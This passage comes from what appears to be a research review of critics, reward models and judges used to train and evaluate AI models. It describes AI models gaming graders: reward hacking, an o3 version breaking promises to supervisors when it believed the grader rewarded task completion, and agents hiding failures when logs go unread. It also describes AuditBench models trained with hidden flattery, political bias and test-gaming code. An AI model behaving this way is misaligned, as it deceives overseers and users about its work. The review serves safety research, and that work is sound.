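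Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Examples that resemble the test cover only situations like those in the test. They also make the test less useful, because a good score is then only weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. A lack of ethical reasoning in the examples cannot fully explain why they help so little elsewhere, since the larger set of test-like dilemmas also contained good ethical reasoning. The advice set may have done better because it teaches principles without tying them to one kind of story, but the experiment does not separate this from other differences between the sets.

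Other training that was very different from the test also helped. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to harmlessness training also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

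The same examples can also teach different lessons. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. Similarly, a corrected billing report could teach the agent to report every failure, or only failures in code that handles money. A critique that explains why the original report was misleading could make clear which lesson is intended, provided the explanation influences how training updates the weights.

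In Kutasov and colleagues' results, some alignment training carried over, but the most obvious kind did not. However, the audits cover a finite set of failures, most of the experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and the team does not claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

Neither *Teaching Claude Why* nor *Model Spec Midtraining* shows that a critic's output produces lasting alignment. The closest either comes to using a critic is the last step in preparing the advice examples, where Claude reviewed each conversation against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response. Without this step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%. But the learner trained on the rewritten responses, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI, so the result shows that better examples help, not that written criticism does. Song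 and colleagues trained a learner on a critic's output, but they tested it on puzzles, mathematics and writing rather than alignment.

An experiment could combine the two. One copy of the billing agent would train on reports rewritten with a critique, and a second on reports rewritten without one. A third would also learn to predict the critiques. Researchers would then give all three copies unrelated work, such as summarising a laboratory experiment in which one measurement had failed, and count how often each mentioned the failure.

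## What training pressure does to a critic

Suppose a critic judges 1,000 of the billing agent's old reports and gets nearly all of them right. The developer then starts rewarding the agent whenever the critic approves a report. The agent learns to write reports that win approval, including ones the critic approves by mistake. Soon the critic is judging reports unlike any in the test, so its old accuracy figure no longer applies.

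### Choosing the answer with the highest score

Let $v(y)$ be the true quality of an answer $y$, $s(y)$ the critic's score and $e(y)$ the critic's error, so that

$$s(y)=v(y)+e(y).$$

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the critic greatly overrates it. Training favours high scores whatever their cause, so the critic overrates the selected answers on average, even if its errors average zero over all answers.

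The simplest kind of training pressure is best-of-$n$ selection, in which a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a rule for the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If both average zero, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

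Suppose a critic's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any score is then error. The critic still picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time. The best-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.55 but an average true quality of only 1.77, while a perfect critic would pick an answer with an average quality of 2.51.

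In this case more selection still helps, but true quality improves less than the score does. More selection starts to do harm if the critic badly overrates a few rare answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a true quality of −2 but contains a trick that earns it a score of 8.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
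| 1,000 | 6.7 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | −2.0 |

The score rises throughout the table, while true quality rises and then collapses. A fixed test would probably not have revealed the trick, because the trick lowers the critic's accuracy on random pairs by less than 0.2 percentage points. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than selection, since each success makes the learner more likely to use the trick again.

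### How far an evaluator can be pushed

Gao's team measured this effect in 2022 on reward models, which output only a number. Human labels were too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preference labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

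For best-of-$n$ selection, the large model's score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the selected answers have drifted from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting level at $\alpha/\beta$. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula from data up to that point, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers. For reinforcement learning, $\beta\log d$ replaces $\beta d$.

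Larger reward models withstood more training pressure. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger learner did not exploit the reward model any sooner than a smaller one. Penalising drift worked much like stopping training early, and did not improve the true score at a given amount of drift.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. They also warn that a more capable learner might deliberately manipulate its evaluator, and that their curves might no longer hold if it did. Their own models were too weak to do this.

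Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

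Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ the drift that the developer permits. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, more drift gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to 1,000,000, raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

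Aouad and colleagues' experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest trained reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak improvement, while plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. They only selected or reweighted existing answers, and have not tested the formula with human preferences or with a model being trained. If it holds in those settings too, collecting more labels is an expensive way to make an evaluator withstand more training.

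Overoptimisation can look like success during training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes runs in which the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline. Similarly, under RRM-32B, the reward model with poor reasons, the reward rose while the learner collapsed.

### Learners that aim at the grader

A model can find a critic's weaknesses by accident, because training reinforces whatever happens to score well. It can also infer what the critic rewards and aim for that. Both kinds of model are hard to distinguish from one that aims to do what its users want, because all three behave well as long as the critic rewards good behaviour.

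Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They worked with successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and other documents set in an invented world. In this world the grader prefers one style of code, such as list comprehensions, and users prefer the alternative, explicit loops.
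2. One copy of the model under test trains on these documents. Another copy trains on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses the first style.

Let $p_1$ be the share of tasks in which the first copy uses the style that its grader prefers, and $p_2$ the share in which the second copy uses that same style, which its grader dislikes. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds,

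$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A value above zero means the model sides with the grader. The documents need to describe what both the grader and users want, because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might assume that users shared them. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, where a model may recognise a test. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

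Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users or the leadership against a party other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little over the training run.

Another test measured honesty by whether a model kept a promise to its supervisor when it could finish its task only by breaking it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap on the log-odds scale from about 0.75 to 4.2. With no documents at all, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so its honesty in the other condition seems to have depended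 on believing that the grader rewarded honesty.

The o3 results come from one training run without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a small project done during a training course, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, but it does not refute the o3 result.

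Suppose the grader is a critic, and the billing agent expects the critic to always read the command log. The agent may then report every failure, and the critic will be right to approve each report. If the agent later infers that nobody reads the logs for a new product, it may go back to writing "All tests pass." Making the critic more accurate would not prevent this, because a perfect critic gives the same reward to an agent that aims to be honest and one that aims to win approval.

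Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that reward-seeking weakens alignment training as well as alignment tests. Correcting a reward-seeker may teach it only what this grader rewards in this setting. They cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Written critiques could add to the problem because they reveal to the learner what the critic checks and, by omission, what it does not. No experiment here compares written critiques with scores on this point.

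*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind this, so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have mostly been qualitative.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if the learner was very unlikely to try it at first.

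Training in more environments might favor working out what the grader wants over learning habits that work in only one environment. Suppose an agent earns a reward on 100 tasks. If all of them come from one environment, a habit that works only there gets reinforced up to 100 times. If they come from 50 environments, a habit tied to one of them gets reinforced about twice, but working out what the grader wants can be rewarded on all 100 tasks.

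That would be a problem for developers, because more varied training is the usual fix for a learner that has learned the wrong lesson. It works when some of the new situations reward the right behaviour and penalise the wrong one, but a learner that correctly anticipates each grader is never penalised.

### Letting the critic change with the learner

A developer can make a critic harder to exploit by training it as the learner improves. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, do this with an outside check that decides who is right:

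1. The learner writes several answers to a request.
2. For each answer, the critic names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input on which a program will fail.
3. The outside check tests that one point.
4. If the error is real, the critic earns 1 and the learner 0. If it is not, the learner earns 1 and the critic 0.

An answer is fully correct only if it passes every possible test, but nobody can run every possible test on a program. The critic instead looks for the test that the answer is likeliest to fail:

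$$\max_{\text{learner}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y,c)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, $c$ is the point the critic raises, and $R$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The criteria change during training because the critic writes a new criterion for each answer and learns which criteria expose the current learner's mistakes. The critic gets no reward for inventing errors, as long as the outside check is reliable.

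In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks, and a fixed reward model reached only 72.3%. The gains in programming were smaller. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score across several benchmarks rose from 55.1% to 56.6% with RLAC, compared with 55.9% for a method that ran the test cases supplied with the training problems. But RLAC used 2,000 training problems instead of 22,000 and ran about 2% as many test cases.

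Wu and colleagues tested what the changing critic contributed by repeating the biography experiment on the smaller Qwen3-4B with a frozen critic and, separately, with an outside check that gave random answers.

| Set-up | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random outside check | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
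| Critic trained with the learner | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The frozen critic's learner got a slightly higher share of its facts right, partly by stating fewer of them. Someone who wanted an informative biography would prefer the last row, while someone who mainly wanted to avoid errors might prefer the frozen critic.

The programming experiment shows more clearly how a frozen critic becomes less effective as the learner adapts. The share of its test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, and it began to repeat small variations of its earlier tests. The share for the trained critic stayed above 39%. The learner's benefit was again modest. It solved 93.3% of the 164 problems in HumanEval instead of 92.1%, a difference of two problems.

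Other methods also renew the evaluator. Ye and Benton retrained their judge on fresh expert feedback, and Kim and colleagues trained the TAISCORE critic and its learner in turn. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If the developer divides training into $k$ equal stages and fits a new reward model to fresh feedback before each one, the true score should rise by

$$\beta d\log k.$$

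The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as reliable as the first, and none of these groups has yet tested the formula. The estimate also covers only the decline caused by unfamiliar answers. Random errors in the scores reduce the improvement by the same proportion however often the developer updates the reward model.

RLAC depends even more on a source of truth outside the two models, as the random check shows. For the billing agent, an outside check could rerun the deleted test or search the log, but it could not easily determine whether a report with no false sentences is still misleading.

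### When two models drift together

If a learner and a critic train together without an outside check, they can come to make the same mistakes. The critic then flags fewer and fewer problems, which looks like progress.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tried an extreme version in which one small model was both the critic and the model being trained. It answered questions, mostly about itself, and after each answer chose its own reward from 0 to 9 with no criteria. The 60 runs started from the same model but produced models that behaved differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another said its own answer deserved "a full Band 10/10". Training did not directly reward high ratings, yet the ratings still changed the models' behavior in ways nobody had chosen. Zhong describes this as a toy project, and a larger model with explicit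 criteria might be more stable.

A critic can also pass on traits unrelated to the task. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's hidden traits can reach a learner through the judge's scores. The signal was small, but it would be hard to notice because a person reading the scores would see only an assessment of the task.

Training can reduce variety even when the critic makes no serious mistakes. Suppose there are four equally good ways to write a billing report, the agent uses each 25% of the time, and the critic slightly prefers one of them. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the preferred way against each of the others by 1.2, the agent will use it 67% of the time after ten rounds and 93% after twenty, even though the reports are no better.

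The loss of variety also affects later training, because GRPO gets little signal from near-identical answers. A critic trained alongside the agent would also see few examples of the other three kinds of report and might become worse at judging them. In the self-training experiments of *Mind the Gap*, models that trained on answers they had approved themselves lost variety within a few rounds. Penalising drift from the original model slows this but also limits how much the learner can improve.

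### Keeping some critics out of training

A developer with five good critics could train the learner on all of them, or train on four and use the fifth only to measure the result. The argument for holding one back is that a learner can get a critic's approval by exploiting its errors, so approval from a critic used in training is weaker evidence that an answer is good. A critic left out of training should still reject answers that were approved only because of the other critics' errors.

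This works only if the held-out critic makes different mistakes from the critics used in training. A trick that fools four critics built on one model will probably fool a fifth built on the same model, and Goel and colleagues found that even models from different developers increasingly make similar mistakes.

The developer must also avoid optimising against the held-out critic by hand. Picking the best of ten training runs by the critic's score is best-of-10 selection. If the critic's errors in scoring whole runs are as large as the real differences between the runs, the chosen run's lead over the average will look twice as large as it is. Adjusting the training until the critic stops flagging problems is worse, because there is no limit on the number of adjustments.

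Reward-seeking also undermines the argument for holding a critic back from training. Højmark and colleagues count evaluators used in tests and monitors used after release as graders too. A learner that tries to score well with any grader it detects may therefore behave well for a critic that was not used in its training. Holding a critic back protects against tricks aimed at particular critics, but much less against a general habit of behaving well when observed.

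The drawback of holding a critic out of training is that the learner cannot learn from what the critic notices. Suppose one training run in five produces an agent that hides failures, and the critic would catch 80% of such agents. If the developer holds the critic out and discards every agent it catches, 16% of the training runs are wasted and 4.8% of the remaining agents hide failures. If the developer trains on the critic and every agent learns to satisfy it, no runs are discarded, but the critic's approval no longer shows which agents hide failures. Training on the critic is then the better option only if it lowers the true rate of such agents from 20% to below 4.8%.

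Training on an imperfect critic might still improve a model's behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose before it fell, so moderate training on an imperfect evaluator brought real improvement. Kutasov and colleagues' advice examples reduced misbehaviour in situations quite unlike the training. Keeping a critic out of training also does not guarantee that it stays accurate. Li found that judges accepted a larger share of the failures of more capable agents, so a critic that never changes could become outdated as models become more capable.

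A developer who trains on every good critic still needs some other measure, such as human judgements of a random sample, to know when to stop. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues could not tell from the training reward that quality had peaked. They could tell only from the scores of a large reward model that they had kept out of the optimisation.

Training on criticism makes most sense when an outside check can confirm the criticism, because the learner then finds it hard to win approval without doing the work. Where no such check exists, as with misleading but literally true reports, training can more easily teach concealment, and a critic kept out of training is more useful. The developer would also have to replace that critic from time to time. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that developers build benchmarks dynamically and update them quickly, because later models may train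 on data like the test questions and get inflated scores.

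## How critics themselves are tested

Before relying on a critic, a developer has to find out how often it is right. Another model could do the checking. Suppose a critic says that the billing agent deleted a test, and a second model confirms it. The second model can also be mistaken, so somebody has to check its judgments too, and a third model would only move the problem. DeepSeek's meta-verifier, for example, checked criticism of proofs, but it had learned to do so from mathematicians' scores. The regress stops only when a check rests on something other than a model's opinion. Researchers have four main ways to arrange this:

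| Where the checking stops | What this assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts label a sample | Experts recognise a good judgment when they see one | Work too hard for the experts, and choices that depend on taste |
| Researchers plant a flaw | Planted flaws resemble real ones | Flaws that nobody thought to plant |
| The task has an exact answer | Judges that do well on such tasks also do well on others | Honesty and harm, which rarely have an answer key |
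| Two judgments must stand in a known relation | Researchers know how a given change should affect the judgment | Judges that are consistently wrong |

A programmer could test the billing critic by comparing 200 of its critiques with the agent's logs. A tester could delete a test, much as contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT. A program could rerun the tests and compare the results with the critic's verdicts. The tester could also add a false claim to a report and check that the critic's score does not go up. This check works even if nobody knows the correct score.

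### Benchmarks that score the verdict

Many tests of judges compare their verdicts with people's preferences. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue that this fails on difficult questions, where crowdworkers may choose the longer or more plausible response over the correct one. Their benchmark checks verdicts against exact answers instead. GPT-4o answered hard exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems several times each, and the team kept the questions that the model got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 test pairs contains one right and one wrong answer, both written by the same model, so differences in style are little help in telling them apart. As a judge, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on these pairs, while GPT-5 scored 84.9% in Xu and colleagues' later tests.

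In RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the model normally has to pick the best of four responses. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the test has 1,865 cases on factual accuracy, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues collected new prompts from people, and models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. They also report that scores correlate highly with a reward model's usefulness in practice. By contrast, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

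A judge's rank depends heavily on the benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, and 19th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 16th to fifth. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on all three benchmarks. Some of these differences in rank mean little because the judges' scores, which measured agreement beyond chance, were close together on MT-Bench. They spanned only 13.5 points there, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench, so a small difference in score on MT-Bench could move a judge several places.

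Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, suggest that such disagreements also arise because judges weigh the same attributes differently. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and the 18 who gave a consistent answer all rated the first more insightful. In general, when two of these judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes they compared. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 selected cases, agreeing on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attributes.

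A judge can lose points on a preference benchmark because its priorities differ from the labellers'. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to each judge's existing attribute judgments, which raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. But the judges also disagreed about accuracy, which is usually not a matter of taste. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more accurate only 64.2% of the time.

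Agreement with human labels can also be easy to achieve. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built simple predictors that use only the surface form of the responses. These reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge that agrees with people about two-thirds of the time might therefore be relying on surface form alone.

### Benchmarks that score the critique or the revision

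A right verdict says little about the critique that comes with it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people assess critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that scores only verdicts:

| | Good critique | Poor critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Wrong verdict | 14.6% | 4.1% |

In this sample, 68% of the critiques with a correct verdict were good, compared with 78% of those with a wrong verdict, so a correct verdict did not indicate a better critique.

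One alternative is to score the text of the critique. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides reference critiques for nine tasks, including translation, chat, harmful requests, mathematics and code. GPT-4 drafted these references and experts corrected them. The test set has 3,608 items for written critiques. GPT-4 scores each new critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference, whose score is fixed at 8.

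Lan and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of critiques by comparing its scores with people's. The correlation was 0.66 when GPT-4 had a reference critique and 0.47 when it did not, while the average human level was 0.79. GPT-4's agreement with people therefore depended heavily on the references, which exist only because experts could correct them. GPT-4-turbo also ranked first among the 35 models tested, with an overall score of 7.81, but that ranking is hard to trust fully because versions of GPT-4 drafted the references and scored the critiques.

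CriticEval also tested how well models score critiques when given the references. The models' scores had an average correlation with human scores of 0.23 for mathematics and code but only 0.03 for the other five tasks, which include harmlessness. Most of these models are now obsolete, but the gap suggests that a model's skill at judging critiques in mathematics may not carry over to subjects closer to alignment.

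Reference critiques work less well for evaluating open-ended criticism. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' critiques of photographs with people's and found that similarity to a human critique was a poor measure of quality. Its four judges agreed on how similar two critiques were, but not on which was more useful.

One way to test a critic is to have people check each of its critiques. For *Counsel* (2026), people marked model judges' criticisms of AI agents as correct, badly reasoned or unnecessary. On data-analysis tasks, 43% of Qwen3's criticisms were fully correct, compared with 60% of gpt-oss-120B's. On customer-service tasks, Qwen3 was slightly ahead, with 63% against 58%. These figures measure precision, so they do not count faults that the judges missed.

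RealCritic grades the corrections that critiques lead to, not the critiques themselves. A model criticises a solution to a mathematics or multiple-choice question and then corrects it, and the score is the share of corrected solutions that are right. About half of the 2,093 original solutions are wrong, so leaving them all unchanged would score about 50%. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 65.6%, and the other five models scored 55.1–61.0%. When the models criticised their own answers, o1-mini improved by 3.3 points on average, while the others lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points.

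On RealCritic, the best solver was not the best critic. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved 67.6% of the problems at the first attempt and o1-mini solved 59.3%, but o1-mini was about seven points better at correcting other models' solutions. The benchmark dates from January 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

A model could also ignore the original solution and solve the problem from scratch, which would earn the same score as a good critique. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and checked the outputs to discourage this. But the same model writes both the critique and the correction, so the benchmark does not test whether a different learner could use the critique.

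### Finding the faulty step

A critique is much easier to check, and usually more useful, if it identifies exactly where something went wrong. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tests whether critics can do this by planting errors in 450 solutions to competition problems. People had marked every step of these solutions as correct. A language model then rewrote one step near the middle of each so that it looked plausible but did not follow, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

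In one test, the judge received the solution up to the altered step and had to determine whether that step followed. In the other, it received the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step. Both tests also used the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Rejects the altered step | Rejects the original step | Names the altered step | Objects to a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
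| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best judge at rejecting altered steps but the worst at finding them in a whole solution. It led at rejecting altered steps partly because it rejected more steps in general, including almost three times as many sound steps as the other two judges.

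The false alarms on whole solutions are the more serious problem. If one solution in ten contained an error, o4-mini, the best of the three, would flag about 46 of every 100 solutions but identify the real error in only about 7. A supervisor who followed up every flag would waste most of the effort.

Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate the reasoning's completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% missing, the judges still gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3, while the reference scores averaged 2.2. This part of the benchmark still relies on a model's judgment to test the judges, because the reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps.

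Researchers who plant an error know exactly where it is, but planted errors may be unrepresentative. All three judges rejected 79.8% of the altered steps, and Mittal and Arike acknowledge that the wording may have given some of them away. For o4-mini, the hardest alterations contained few mathematical symbols. This suggests that critics may struggle with agents' reports, which are mostly ordinary prose. ProcessBench, the test on which FARE-20B matched GPT-5, uses errors that models made on their own. These errors are realistic, but people have to find each one first.

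### Relations that must hold between judgments

Even when nobody knows what score a response deserves, it is sometimes clear how an edit should change the score. Testers can then make the edit and check whether the critic's score changes that way. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it for programs whose correct output is unknown.

A test can edit a critic's input in a way that should not change its verdict, like the swapped labels in Tapwal and colleagues' experiments, or in a way that should. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge has to pass both kinds of test. On scales from 0 to 1, the judges they selected for stability scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict after an irrelevant edit, but only 0.319 for changing it after a small edit that mattered. These judges noticed more often when a claim was made broader than when it was made more definite. Such a judge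 might object when "most tests pass" becomes "all tests pass", yet miss the change from "all tests should pass" to "all tests pass".

The right relations depend on what the judge is supposed to measure. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for brevity and may raise its score for coverage, so a fixed list of edits does not suit every judge. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, have an AI agent design the tests for each judge:

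1. The agent reads the judge's instructions and some typical inputs, and lists what a reliable judge of this kind must be able to do.
2. For each ability, it writes recipes. A recipe consists of an edit and the effect that the edit should have on the score.
3. It applies each recipe to real texts.
4. GPT-5.2 votes three times on whether the recipe fits the judge's purpose, whether the edited text follows the recipe, and whether the expected effect applies to this text.
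5. The judge scores the texts, and a program checks whether the expected relation holds.

For a judge of toxicity, one ability is to recognise insults that contain no swear words. The agent took a neutral summary of a neighbourhood energy programme and added a sentence comparing the local association to a daycare room that needs large print and pictures. If $s_{\text{before}}$ and $s_{\text{after}}$ are the toxicity scores, the test requires

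$$s_{\text{after}}\ge s_{\text{before}}-\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for random variation. Nobody has to decide how toxic the sentence is. The test is undemanding, since a judge that gave every text the same score would pass it. SANE therefore has other requirements too, including one on the range of scores that a judge uses.

SANE produced 108 suitable recipes for testing judges of five qualities, while an earlier tool with a fixed, human-written list had seven. After validation, 31 of SANE's recipes exposed at least one fault, and together they found faults in the judges of all five qualities. The earlier tool found none in the judges of toxicity or professionalism.

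Ludwick and Hsiao then compared SANE with human evidence. They ranked 11 models by how often each passed SANE's tests for judging whether a summary is faithful to its source, and ranked them again by how well they distinguished faithful from unfaithful summaries that people had labelled. The correlation between the rankings was 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the earlier tool. This is encouraging, but it covers only one quality and a small number of models. The regress also remains, because SANE's fourth step relies on a model, GPT-5.2, to decide which tests are valid. If GPT-5.2 misunderstood what counts as an insult, SANE could report a fault in a judge that was right.

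### Asking a judge the right question

An exact answer key can also show that researchers have been asking a judge the wrong question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations of why a system of rules had refused a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to refuse them. Gemma 4 12B explained that their assets were too high, which was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would still be refused because of the home.

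An explanation is useful in this sense if changing the facts it mentions could reverse the decision. Let $x$ be the application, $\Delta$ the facts that the explanation cites and the applicant is free to change, and $D$ the rules. The explanation $e$ is valid if

$$\exists\,y:\;D(y)=\text{allow}\quad\text{and}\quad y\text{ matches }x\text{ on everything outside }\Delta.$$

A program can check exactly whether an applicant could succeed by changing the facts cited in an explanation, by trying every possible change to them. Arunkumar V did this for seven sets of rules on computer access and public benefits, using explanations by 20 models. For 37% of the explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, the applicant still could not succeed by changing the cited facts.

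Three language-model judges then rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5. To measure how well their ratings separated valid explanations from invalid ones, Arunkumar V used the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in Needham's work on test awareness. If $s^+$ is the rating of a random valid explanation and $s^-$ that of a random invalid one,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(s^+=s^-).$$

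Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a judge only passes or fails explanations, and passes 90% of the valid ones and 80% of the invalid ones. If we pair a random valid explanation with a random invalid one, the valid one does better 18% of the time and the two tie 74% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.18 + 0.37 = 0.55, which is only slightly better than guessing.

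| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC: are the reasons correct? | AUROC: would acting on it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges saw the rules and the application for both questions. GPT-6 Luna could evidently tell whether the explanation would help, but it did not use this ability when rating whether the reasons were correct. Ratings of correctness barely predicted whether the reasons were true, with an AUROC of 0.54–0.56. They also failed to predict usefulness, which is less surprising because a true reason can be useless.

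The verdict on a critique also depends on what the judge is asked. Suppose a critique of the billing agent's work mentions the rounding error but not the deleted test. A judge should approve the critique when asked whether it is correct, but not when asked whether the report would be accurate if the agent did exactly what the critique says. The first question tests faithfulness and the second comes close to testing learnability, so a developer needs to ask both.

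The judge must also be strong enough to answer the changed question, as Qwen3.8 shows, and only the exact check revealed which judges were. That check was lenient, because an explanation counted as valid if some change to the facts it cited would work, even if it did not recommend that change. When three smaller models told applicants what to change, following the advice exactly worked in only 59–64% of the cases that counted as valid. Arunkumar V's tasks also come with complete written rules, which a judge of honesty does not have.

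### Models with a known hidden behaviour

Researchers can also test a whole audit by planting a concealed fault in a model through training, then checking whether an auditing agent finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that only returns the answers needed to pass the tests and presenting it as a complete solution.

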